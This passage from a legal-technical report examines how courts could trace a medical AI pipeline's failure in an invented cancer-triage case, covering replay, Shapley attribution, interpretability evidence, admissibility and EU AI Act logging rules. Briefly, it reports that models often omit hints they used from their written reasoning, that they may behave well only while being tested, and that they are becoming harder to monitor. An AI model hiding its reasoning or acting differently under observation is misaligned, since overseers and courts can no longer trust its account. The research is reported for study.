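The experts Chen and colleagues employed often disagreed at first about where a run had gone wrong. Part of the difficulty is that researchers define the decisive step differently, and in the invented case the definitions could point to different defendants.

Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is the triage ranking, assuming a correct ranking would have led to a follow-up. Chen and colleagues shift the blame to a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, which in this case is the radiologist. Shah selects the last step at which a different decision could still have made the run succeed, which is the assistant's failure to book the appointment. Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step whose own action made the most difference,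 and the two rules selected different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs.

The law doesn't require a single decisive step, because several careless parties can each be a but-for cause of the same harm. A court should therefore be wary of an expert who names "the" cause. The vendor's expert would favor Chen and colleagues' definition, while the radiologist's expert would favor the one from Who&When. Which definition is better depends on who had a duty to check whom, which judges are supposed to decide.

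### Running the case again

Replay means running a recorded case again with one part changed, to see whether the outcome changes. It comes much closer to answering the but-for question than reading the record does. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that improves AI agents by studying their failures, reports that reading a record identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that failed, and concludes that finding the step requires a rerun. A replay of the invented case would go as follows.

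1. Restore the pipeline to its state just before the triage ranking, with the same scan, software versions and queue.
2. Run it without changing anything, and check that it behaves as it did the first time.
3. Go back, replace the low ranking with the correct one, and let every later component carry on from there.
4. Repeat both runs many times, because some components behave partly at random, and compare how often each version misses the follow-up.

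The unchanged runs matter because an AI system that failed once may succeed on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026) used this control in *ReplayRCA*. They had AI agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling recalls, and collected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Thirteen AI models each studied the failures and proposed one replacement action for each failed run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. Replacements from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged runs. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

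Canale and Soulis also report that always naming the last step inflates scores on some older benchmarks, where that answer is right 67% to 96% of the time. When they forced a strong model to make its repair at the last step, it lost 17.1 points. This is a useful warning for courts, because people in Carro and Lagnado's experiments tended to blame whichever component acted last.

A successful repair doesn't show where things first went wrong, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If the assistant had booked the appointment, the patient would have had a follow-up whatever the triage tool did. This shows that the assistant could have prevented the delay, but not whether the vendor contributed to it. Replay may also show that a repair could have rescued few of the failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), only 7.6% of 198 failed coding runs were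 recoverable when researchers applied the known repair partway through, although another way of defining the repair gave a very different share.

### What gets in the way of a faithful replay

Random outputs are the most familiar obstacle. Operators can set a language model to choose its most likely word every time, which should make it give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment in which engineers did this, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed, and they became identical once the engineers corrected for this. A hospital using a commercial service can't make that correction, so its expert must usually compare failure rates over many runs.

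Hidden details can also make a replay differ from the original. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in a simulated set of phone apps. Using the recorded settings, they reproduced 42. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, they reproduced 68. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time on a login. When they compared only the final databases and test results, the counts were 66 and 70. But in one case, two reconstructions that matched on every check still differed in a login credential, and a later command that worked in one failed in the other.

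Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made all 24 match. An expert who shows a court that five replays gave the same result has therefore not shown that they match what happened. But the differences didn't change the final grade in any of the runs, so a defendant who finds a small mismatch shouldn't be able to dismiss the whole replay.

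Updated models are harder to deal with. By the time the family sues, the vendor has probably changed its tool, and the model firm may have retired the model it ran on. Testing the current version doesn't establish what the old one did. Mahale adds that even the same model can give different answers on different chips or supporting software, so the log has to identify those too. Only the model firm can keep the old model available, and it may have no commercial reason to.

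Some components can't take part in a replay. A replay shouldn't book real appointments, so the expert needs a simulated booking system, and Shah's method has so far worked only with simulated tools. The radiologist poses the biggest problem, because she now knows how the case ended and her second reading of the scan would be very weak evidence. The expert could instead include the scan in a batch given to radiologists who know nothing about the case. That would measure what competent radiologists do with this scan at the top of the queue, which also bears on whether she was at fault.

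### When either failure would have been enough

Changing one part at a time works badly if two parts would each have caused the failure alone. Suppose the low ranking would have led to a missed follow-up whatever the assistant did, and the assistant would have lost the booking whatever the ranking was. An expert who corrects only the ranking or only the assistant finds that the pipeline still misses the follow-up. Each firm can then truthfully say that the follow-up would have been missed even without its own mistake.

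Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture, are the usual response. The calculation starts with both parts working, breaks them one after the other, and credits each part with the change that occurs when it breaks. It then averages each part's credit over every possible order. If either failure is enough to cause the miss, the first part to break gets all the credit. If the miss requires both failures, the second part gets it all. In both cases, each part averages one half.

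| What the expert corrects | Follow-up if either failure is enough | Follow-up if the miss requires both failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Missed | Missed |
| Ranking only | Missed | Booked |
| Assistant only | Missed | Booked |
| Both | Booked | Booked |
| Shapley share of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shah tested the method on a simulated run with a planted failure that happened only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The shares added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. Changing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the true total. When a run has many steps, there are too many orderings of them to try, so Shah samples some at random.

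Under the ordinary but-for test, both careless firms caused the miss if it required both failures, but the family needs the exception from *Clements* if either failure alone was enough. Each firm's Shapley share is one half in both situations, so the shares don't reflect the distinction that matters most to a court. The four runs in the table are more useful evidence than the shares that summarise them. The run in which the expert corrects both parts can show that the two failures together caused the missed follow-up, which is close to what McLachlin's first condition requires. The shares might help the firms divide the damages afterwards, although judges divide them by degree of fault, and a component can have a large influence without anyone having been careless.

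Proposals to build responsibility into the records face the same problem. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to keep a running account of each party's contribution to a harm. They define that contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if the party's decisions had been removed or neutralised. A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm. Any remaining share falls on institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap.

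The foreseeability condition resembles the one in negligence law, and it sensibly stops a firm from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant. But Hu and colleagues measure contribution by removing one party at a time. If either failure alone was enough to cause the harm, removing just the vendor's mistake or just the assistant's changes nothing, so both firms have a contribution of zero. All responsibility then falls on the institutions, even if both firms were careless. Hu and colleagues also say that no foreseeable contributor should escape through the complexity of the system, but that protection applies only to parties whose contribution is above zero. They could probably fix this by using Shapley values instead.

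Even without two sufficient failures, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a component was harmless. Mahale shows this with a simulated chain in which an early step retrieves information and a later step usually acts on it, but reverses it one time in ten. The outcome depends equally on the two steps. When the later step reverses the information, changing the early step moves the outcome one way directly and equally far the other way through the later step. If the replay reuses the original random draws, the measured effect in those runs is exactly zero, even though the early step matters. If the later steps draw afresh, a step with no connection to the outcome looks exactly as influential as the retrieval. A vendor's expert who testifies that "we changed our component and nothing happened" should have to explain how the replay handled random draws.

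### A replay of the invented case

Suppose the family's expert overcomes all these obstacles. The vendor has kept the old version of its tool, the other firms cooperate, and radiologists new to the case read the scan. The pipeline misses the follow-up in 90% of runs with the triage error in place and in 35% with the error corrected. The case and its figures are invented.

The chance that the error caused the miss is at least (90 − 35)/90, or 61%, by the formula for the probability of causation. It is at most 65/90, or 72%, because only 65 runs in 100 produce a follow-up when the ranking is right.

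The expert needs many runs to be confident in that 61%. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 50% to 72%. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about three points either way, and it is much easier to run software 1,000 times than to find 1,000 radiologists. The five continuations per failure that Canale and Soulis used are enough to compare AI models over dozens of cases, but would be far too few for one patient.

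The family still has to connect the missed follow-up to the death. Based on the survival rates, the chance that the delay caused the death is at least 34%. If the two questions are independent, multiplying 61% by 34% gives about 21%. Even the highest possible figure for each would give a result well below 50%.

The 21% figure assumes independence, which probably makes it too high. Small, faint tumours are more likely to be curable, but radiologists are also more likely to miss them wherever they sit in the queue. A correct ranking would then help most with larger tumours, which are harder to cure. Without any assumption about how the two questions are related, the 61% and the 34% are compatible with any figure from 0% to 34%.

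The calculation also assumes that the vendor's carelessness caused the low ranking. Under the error rates assumed earlier, that is only 60% likely, which lowers the 21% to about 12%. If the expert runs a carefully built tool on the same scan and it ranks the scan high, the family can use the 21% figure again.

Suppose the records are perfect, so the expert can reconstruct the original run down to its random draws, and the radiologist's reading is beyond dispute. The expert could then say for certain whether a correct ranking would have led to a follow-up for this patient. If not, the vendor is not a but-for cause and the claim against it fails. If so, the 61% becomes 100%, but the family's overall figure rises only to 34%, because the records don't show whether the cancer was curable.

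Records matter much more when the medical evidence supports the patient's case. The table keeps the late-treatment survival rate at 12% and uses the minimum figures throughout.

| Prompt treatment saves | Chance that the triage error caused the death, if the replay gives 61% | The same chance, if perfect records show that the error caused the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 21% | 34% |
| 62% | 35% | 57% |
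| 90% | 54% | 89% |

The replay is enough for the family to win if prompt treatment cures the cancer 90% of the time. If treatment cures it 62% of the time and the court multiplies the chances, the family loses with only the replay but wins $1,000,000 with perfect records. A jury following the order recommended in *Sacks* might not multiply the chances.

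## Can interpretability show why a model gave a harmful answer?

Perfect records would show that the triage tool ranked the invented patient's scan low, but the family must also prove that someone's carelessness caused the low ranking. The vendor may have trained the tool on badly labelled scans, or the shadow may have been so faint that any reasonable maker's tool would have missed it too. Interpretability methods, which look for what inside a model or in its input produced an output, might distinguish between these explanations. An expert could look for the parts of the scan that most affected the score, follow the computation inside the model, or search for the training examples that contributed to the error. For a language model such as the assistant, the expert could also read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted.

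This evidence is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that an expert can check. An explanation that scores how much each part of the input mattered is faithful if the scores predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes those parts. The changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data, because a model may react oddly to unfamiliar inputs.

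### Heat maps of a scan

The usual evidence for medical images is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions that supposedly influenced the output most. Some methods calculate it from how much small changes inside the network alter the output. Others use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each patch of the image draws on the others. If the map of the invented patient's scan were bright over a rib and blank over the tumour, the family's expert could testify that the tool had ignored the tumour.

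Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven of these methods on an AI system that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid patches of 116 scans, starting with those the heat map ranked highest, and tracked how fast the system's confidence fell. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a lower average confidence over the whole process is better. For comparison, they also hid patches in random order, and they tried several ways of hiding a patch. The table gives some of the averages.

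| Order of hiding patches | Painted black | Filled with the scan's darkest value | Removed from the model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out patches of the scans, the best maps barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When they removed the patches from the computation instead, all three maps easily beat the random order and the best two tied. They trust the removal test most. The black they used lay outside the range of any real scan, and the definition of faithfulness rules out that kind of change. But an expert for either side could pick the version of the test that favours their client, and a judge would need another expert to notice.

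How a map looked was a poor guide to its quality. On a malignant scan, most of the maps highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' test scores differed widely. A radiologist would presumably trust a map that highlights the lesion, but it may not show what the model based its answer on. The breast system was only moderately accurate, with 57% of its answers right, and the ranking of methods might not hold for a stronger one.

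Researchers have had similar trouble with chest X-rays, which are closer to the invented case. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that common methods such as Grad-CAM often fail tests of whether their maps are reproducible and whether the maps change when somebody alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second test matters because a map that stays the same when the model changes can't be describing the model.

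Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output. If the map in the hypothetical case were bright over the tumour, the tool might still have scored the shadow as an old scar.

The same approach works on text and could help identify which sentences of the radiologist's report shaped the assistant's summary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a method for this on 500 examples by deleting sentences in order of their estimated importance. The method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. That result helps researchers choose between the two, but it doesn't show a judge how often the better one is right. An expert examining a single report may do better to delete the recommendation for a repeat scan and run the assistant again.

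### Following the computation

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between a model's input and output, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of its methods. Much of the work looks for circuits, which are sets of the model's parts and connections that are supposed to produce a particular behaviour.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes circuit tracing, which looks for the internal steps that led from a single input to the model's output. Researchers build a replacement model that breaks the original's tangled internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. They draw a graph from the input through the active features to the output. The weight of each link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its influence on the second,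 so a feature with activity 4 and influence 0.5 adds 2. The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers also need to intervene in the original, for example by switching a feature off, and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

Suppose the graph for the invented patient's scan showed that a feature responding to one brand of scanner had pulled the score down, and that the score rose past the hospital's threshold when the expert switched that feature off. The brand of scanner has nothing to do with whether a shadow is cancer, so this would be strong evidence of a defect.

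The vendor's expert might analyse the same tool and find a different circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often that happens on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the simple task of finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An analyst has to choose, among other things, a search method, a replacement for each component the search switches off, and a way to score the result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of these choices, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

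About half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit that passed the scoring threshold. Two of these circuits picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

The disagreement was still 59.4% after Mahale standardised the scoring method, the most influential choice. It was still 27.1% when Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the circuits do carry some information. Mahale tested only one small model on one task and makes no claim about larger models.

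More careful analysts might not solve this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. A circuit may also fit only the inputs on which researchers found it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on arithmetic questions scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on a different task. A score near 1 means the circuit does about as well as the whole model. So a circuit the vendor found on its own test scans might reveal little about how the model handled the invented patient's scan.

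The result of an intervention on one scan is stronger evidence than the explanation of it, because anyone with the model can switch off the same feature and check whether the score crosses the threshold. Whether that feature represents a brand of scanner is a matter of interpretation, and the two sides' experts could disagree about it in good faith.

### Tracing an error to the training data

The pneumonia system in section one classed people with asthma as low risk because of a pattern in its training records. If the vendor in the invented case made a similar mistake, the best evidence of carelessness would be the training scans that caused it. Training-data attribution applies a but-for test to training. It tries to find the examples without which the trained model would have produced a different output.

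The direct way to check an attribution is to remove the examples it identifies and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with language models that had learned deliberately corrupted facts, such as a record that replaced Italy with Canada. Models retrained without the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each subject repeated the false facts less often than models retrained without ten chosen by simpler search methods. Retraining a large commercial model to settle one lawsuit would cost far too much.

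Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model made-up facts, so that only documents the researchers supplied could have been the source. TRAK, an established attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but under 10% when fifty did. EK-FAC, another established method, fell from 70% to 45%. A plain keyword search did well throughout, because the made-up names appeared in both the question and the documents.

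Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual formula, which multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99% confidence, that word counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Most methods then average over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few words that matter. Yu and colleagues dropped the 1 − p and scored each document by its strongest words only, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

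That is a large improvement on a problem that would matter in court, since a careless vendor's training set would probably contain thousands of similar bad scans. But the test used text, and the result may not carry over to images. The family's expert may not need the method anyway. If the vendor hands over the training set, radiologists can check a sample of the labels and count the mistakes, which would show carelessness more plainly than a ranking of influential scans. The expert would still need the vendor to retrain the tool on corrected labels to show that the mistakes lowered this patient's score.

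### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the assistant in the invented case had done so, the family's lawyer would want to read that text aloud in court, because it looks like a note a careful employee made at the time.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint made the difference, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which sums up several years of this work, models frequently use the hint without mentioning it. In the best-known test, published by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old. Later work suggests that the reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it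 to get the answer, and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on one. Deciding whether to book an appointment takes little working out, so the assistant's written reasoning could easily be less faithful.

Training may help models report what they relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removed pieces of information from a question, recorded whether a model's answer changed, and trained the model to name only the pieces that had made a difference. The models' accounts improved. This is again the but-for test, so a developer that used this training would be teaching its model to give the kind of answer a court wants.

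Models may be writing down less of their reasoning, though. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining (the first stage of a language model's training) and to some changes in model design.

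Asking the assistant months later why it didn't book the appointment would provide even weaker evidence, because the reply is new text that the model generates from the transcript. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that for such a reply to count as evidence, researchers would have to identify a state inside the model without relying on the reply. They would then have to change that state while keeping the question the same, to see whether the reply depends on it. The paper adds that such results are only beginning to appear.

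A model's written reasoning can help to prove fault even if it doesn't reflect what the model computed. If remarks about skipping follow-ups had been appearing in the stored text for weeks before the invented patient's case, the assistant's maker could argue that they didn't reflect the model's computation, but it would have trouble explaining why nobody had looked into them.

### When the parties are opponents

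Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests. A company that builds a skin-cancer tool and the doctors who use it both want good explanations, but a bank that refuses a loan wants one that the customer can't contest. The bank can get one without lying by choosing the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and even the model itself.

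Bordt and colleagues concluded that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even when an expert can inspect all of it. On a standard set of credit records, they found over 100 different explanations for each applicant of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast-cancer data, the explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

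Later work has answered part of this objection. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to let a company prove, without revealing its model, that it used the same model for everyone and computed the explanation by the agreed method. This stops the company from swapping models after a legal claim, but the parties must still agree on a method. Mahale's results make agreement harder because they extend the objection to circuits and to analysts acting in good faith.

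Once the parties agree on which change to the input matters, the deletion tests on breast scans and the made-up facts show that some methods predict its effect better than others. Bordt and colleagues thought that tests could rule out unreasonable methods but couldn't show that one plausible explanation was more correct than another, which now seems too pessimistic. A court could reasonably insist that the experts agree on the test before either of them runs it.

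A medical tool can move suddenly from one setting to the other, because the vendor and the hospital cooperate until a patient is hurt. This is a problem for the most developed legal proposal on the subject, Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026). Berz, a lawyer at Oxford, argues that a tool's better average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to use it or follow it. She proposes transparency in two stages.

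1. Before a hospital adopts a tool, doctors should know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly.
2. Once the tool is in use, each output should come with enough explanation for a doctor to see, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it.

A doctor would have to justify departing from the tool's advice only if regulators had approved the tool and a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it. Berz adds that a tool for sorting the queue doesn't excuse a doctor who misses something. In the invented case, the radiologist therefore couldn't defend a careless reading by pointing to the low ranking.

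The first stage is stronger, because vendors can meet it with test results. For the second, Berz suggests heat maps and similar tools, and says that a doctor may be liable for ignoring a map that contradicts the tool's output. But if the map misrepresents how the model reached its output, the doctor could be liable for ignoring a contradiction that was never in the model. Her point about evidence is easier to accept. She says courts may hold it against a hospital if it kept neither an explanation of the AI's output nor a note of how staff weighed it.

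### Would a judge admit the evidence?

Before anyone weighs an expert's testimony, a judge decides whether to admit it. In Canada the test comes from *R. v. Mohan* (1994), in which the Supreme Court excluded a psychiatrist's evidence that a doctor accused of sexual assault didn't fit the profile of the likely offender. Expert evidence must be relevant, necessary because the subject lies beyond ordinary knowledge, not excluded by any other rule, and given by a properly qualified expert.

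*White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Co.* (2015) added that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. It also confirmed a second stage, in which the judge weighs the benefit of the evidence against the risk that it will mislead or waste time. If the science is new, the side offering it must show that it is reliable.

Canadian judges assess the reliability of expert evidence by drawing on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which governs such evidence in American federal courts. Under *Daubert*, a judge considers whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely scientists in the field accept it.

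Suppose the family's expert offers a circuit to explain why the triage tool ranked the invented patient's scan low. This evidence would meet the *Mohan* criteria with little difficulty, because it is relevant to whether the tool was defective and no judge could work it out unaided. The expert might have to be a vendor employee, since few other people know the model, but *White Burgess* held that working for a party doesn't by itself disqualify a witness.

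Reliability is the obstacle. Researchers have tested the technique, and Mahale's test gives something close to an error rate. If only one statement about GPT-2 can be right, 59% of the analyses were wrong even if the most common statement is the correct one. If several can be right, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks, the expert can't tell the court that any one circuit is the reason for the ranking.

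Interpretability also lacks standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on the field to write some, and offers a checklist for claims about circuits and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a write-up contains evidence for each item. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved false, whether others can reproduce them and whether they predict anything new. None met all three requirements. Methods that split a model's activity into features, the family closest to circuit tracing, failed on reproducibility.

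A judge who applied these criteria strictly would probably exclude the circuit as an explanation of the ranking. But the judge might well admit the narrower claim that switching off one feature moved this scan above the threshold, if the other side's expert could repeat the experiment. Heat maps are riskier at the second stage, because a coloured picture of a patient's chest is persuasive whether or not it accurately shows what the model relied on.

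### Is it enough to test what goes in and what comes out?

Bordt and colleagues thought examiners would usually do better to test a system's decisions directly than its explanations. Such tests can provide much of what the family needs. To find out whether the triage tool ignores small tumours near the ribs, an expert can run it on several hundred scans that contain them. Berz cites stress tests in which AI models for hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and the researchers didn't need to look inside the models to discover this.

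Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can miss serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested. They also doubt that current interpretability methods are good enough to catch these failures. But they worry mostly about what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, while a court deals with something that has already happened on a known scan. Testing inputs and outputs is therefore the better main method in court, and it is much easier to defend under *Daubert* because it has an ordinary error rate.

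Interpretability is most useful for deciding what to test. Researchers noticed the asthma mistake because they had also trained a simpler model, with readable rules, on the same pneumonia records. Few people would have thought to check whether asthma lowered the predicted risk. Similarly, if a heat map or circuit points to the brand of scanner, the expert has a reason to run the invented patient's scan, and many others, with the scanner's traces removed. If the ranking changes, the expert can testify about the test without mentioning the circuit.

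Interpretability can therefore support a finding that the tool had a defect, or that it gave no weight to the part of the scan with the tumour. The family must then prove that a reasonable vendor would have found and fixed the problem. Examining the tool cannot show what the radiologist would have done if the scan had been at the top of the queue, or whether the cancer was still curable.

The value of such a finding depends on how much more often it appears when the vendor was careless. The error rates assumed earlier give a 60% chance that carelessness caused the low ranking. Suppose an expert finds that the tool ignored the tumour, and that this finding appears in 80% of misses caused by carelessness and 40% of other misses. These figures, like the case, are invented. Of 100 misses, the finding would then appear in 48 caused by carelessness and 16 others, so the chance that carelessness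 caused the low ranking rises to 48 out of 64, or 75%. If a correct ranking would have led to prompt treatment, the chance that carelessness caused the death rises from about 20% to 26%.

If prompt treatment saved 62% of patients, the family would need to be more than 88% sure that carelessness caused the delay. The interpretability finding would then have to be nearly five times as common in careless misses as in innocent ones. No published test of a heat map or a circuit comes close to establishing a ratio that high.

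## Who must keep records of AI systems, and can an injured person see them?

What the family's expert can test depends on which records the law required the hospital and the firms to keep, and which of them a court can order handed over. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on keeping AI records, but most of those rules haven't taken effect yet. Canada has no comparable rules.

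### What the AI Act requires firms to record

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). Others are products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices that an outside body has to certify. If the hospital in the invented case were in the EU, its triage tool would probably be an Annex I system. The vendor would be the "provider", which puts the system on the market, and the hospital would be the "deployer", which uses it.

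Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Article 12 sets no minimum contents for other systems' logs. The vendor could arguably comply by logging crashes, updates and the daily share of scans ranked low, without storing any one patient's score.

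Mahale found that the European Commission's instruction on logging to the bodies writing technical standards is 32 words long and refers them back to Article 12. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12 and has a separate part for biometric systems. None of its headings concerns tracing an outcome to one component. The draft was open for comment until August 2026 and may still change.

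A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency is more helpful. AESIA (2025) suggests recording the model's version and settings, the input and its source, the output, any alerts, and links to related records. Its example log for an AI system that delivers insulin includes each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, other medicines, and any change the doctor made to the prescription. An expert could use that log to explain much about an overdose, although the example omits the software version that the general list includes.

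Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the invented case, doctors found the cancer nine months after the scan, so a vendor and a hospital that kept to the minimum would have deleted their logs three months before the diagnosis. The family would have a good argument that six months is too short for a tool that looks for cancer, because a missed tumour may take years to show itself, but that argument would not recover the logs.

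As Mahale points out, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. The documentation describes how the tool's parts fit together in general, so the family's expert couldn't use it to find out what those parts did with this scan.

The duties also cover only part of the pipeline. The AI assistant is probably not high-risk unless regulators treat it as a medical device. The firm behind the general model has to document the model but doesn't have to log each use. Article 25 requires a provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, and amendments in 2026 added fines for breaking that duty. But the vendor would get a record from the model firm this way only if it needed one to comply, and Article 12 requires very little logging.

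### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Medical devices containing AI get the later date, as the German law firm FGvW's *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation* also reports. But Annex III mentions systems for triaging emergency patients, so a tool that orders the queue in an emergency department may have to comply by December 2027.

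A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. A hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that keeps no logs, because the vendor sold the first copy in July 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may cover tools built for public hospitals.

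The duties on medical devices may also be reduced before they take effect. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit the Act's requirements for Annex I products because other safety laws protect people equally well. It may limit Article 12. The same regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would do the same for medical devices. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, any logging duty for the triage tool would have to come from medical-device law.

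### A right to an explanation

Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets a person seriously affected by a decision demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers only Annex III systems, so it wouldn't help the invented family with a tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device.

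Even where the right applies, it is limited. The bank must explain that it used a credit score and how much the score counted, but Mahale reads Article 86 as not requiring an explanation of how the system arrived at the score. The provider, which knows most about that, has no duty to the applicant under the Article. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, but someone who suspects a faulty score would need more information than the Article requires.

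Mahale also describes a gap of sixteen months in which people can demand explanations but nobody has to keep the logs that would support them. The gap may be wider, because the exemption for systems already on the market, read literally, suspends the Act for everyone who operates them, including deployers. Article 86 would then apply to almost nothing until the end of 2027. A court might well reject that reading, but a bank could argue for it.

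Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a separate right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR right is missing. The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it probably doesn't cover the invented patient, whose scan was read by a radiologist. However, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The same court ruled in 2025 that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so a bereaved family would have to rely on national law.

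### What Canada requires

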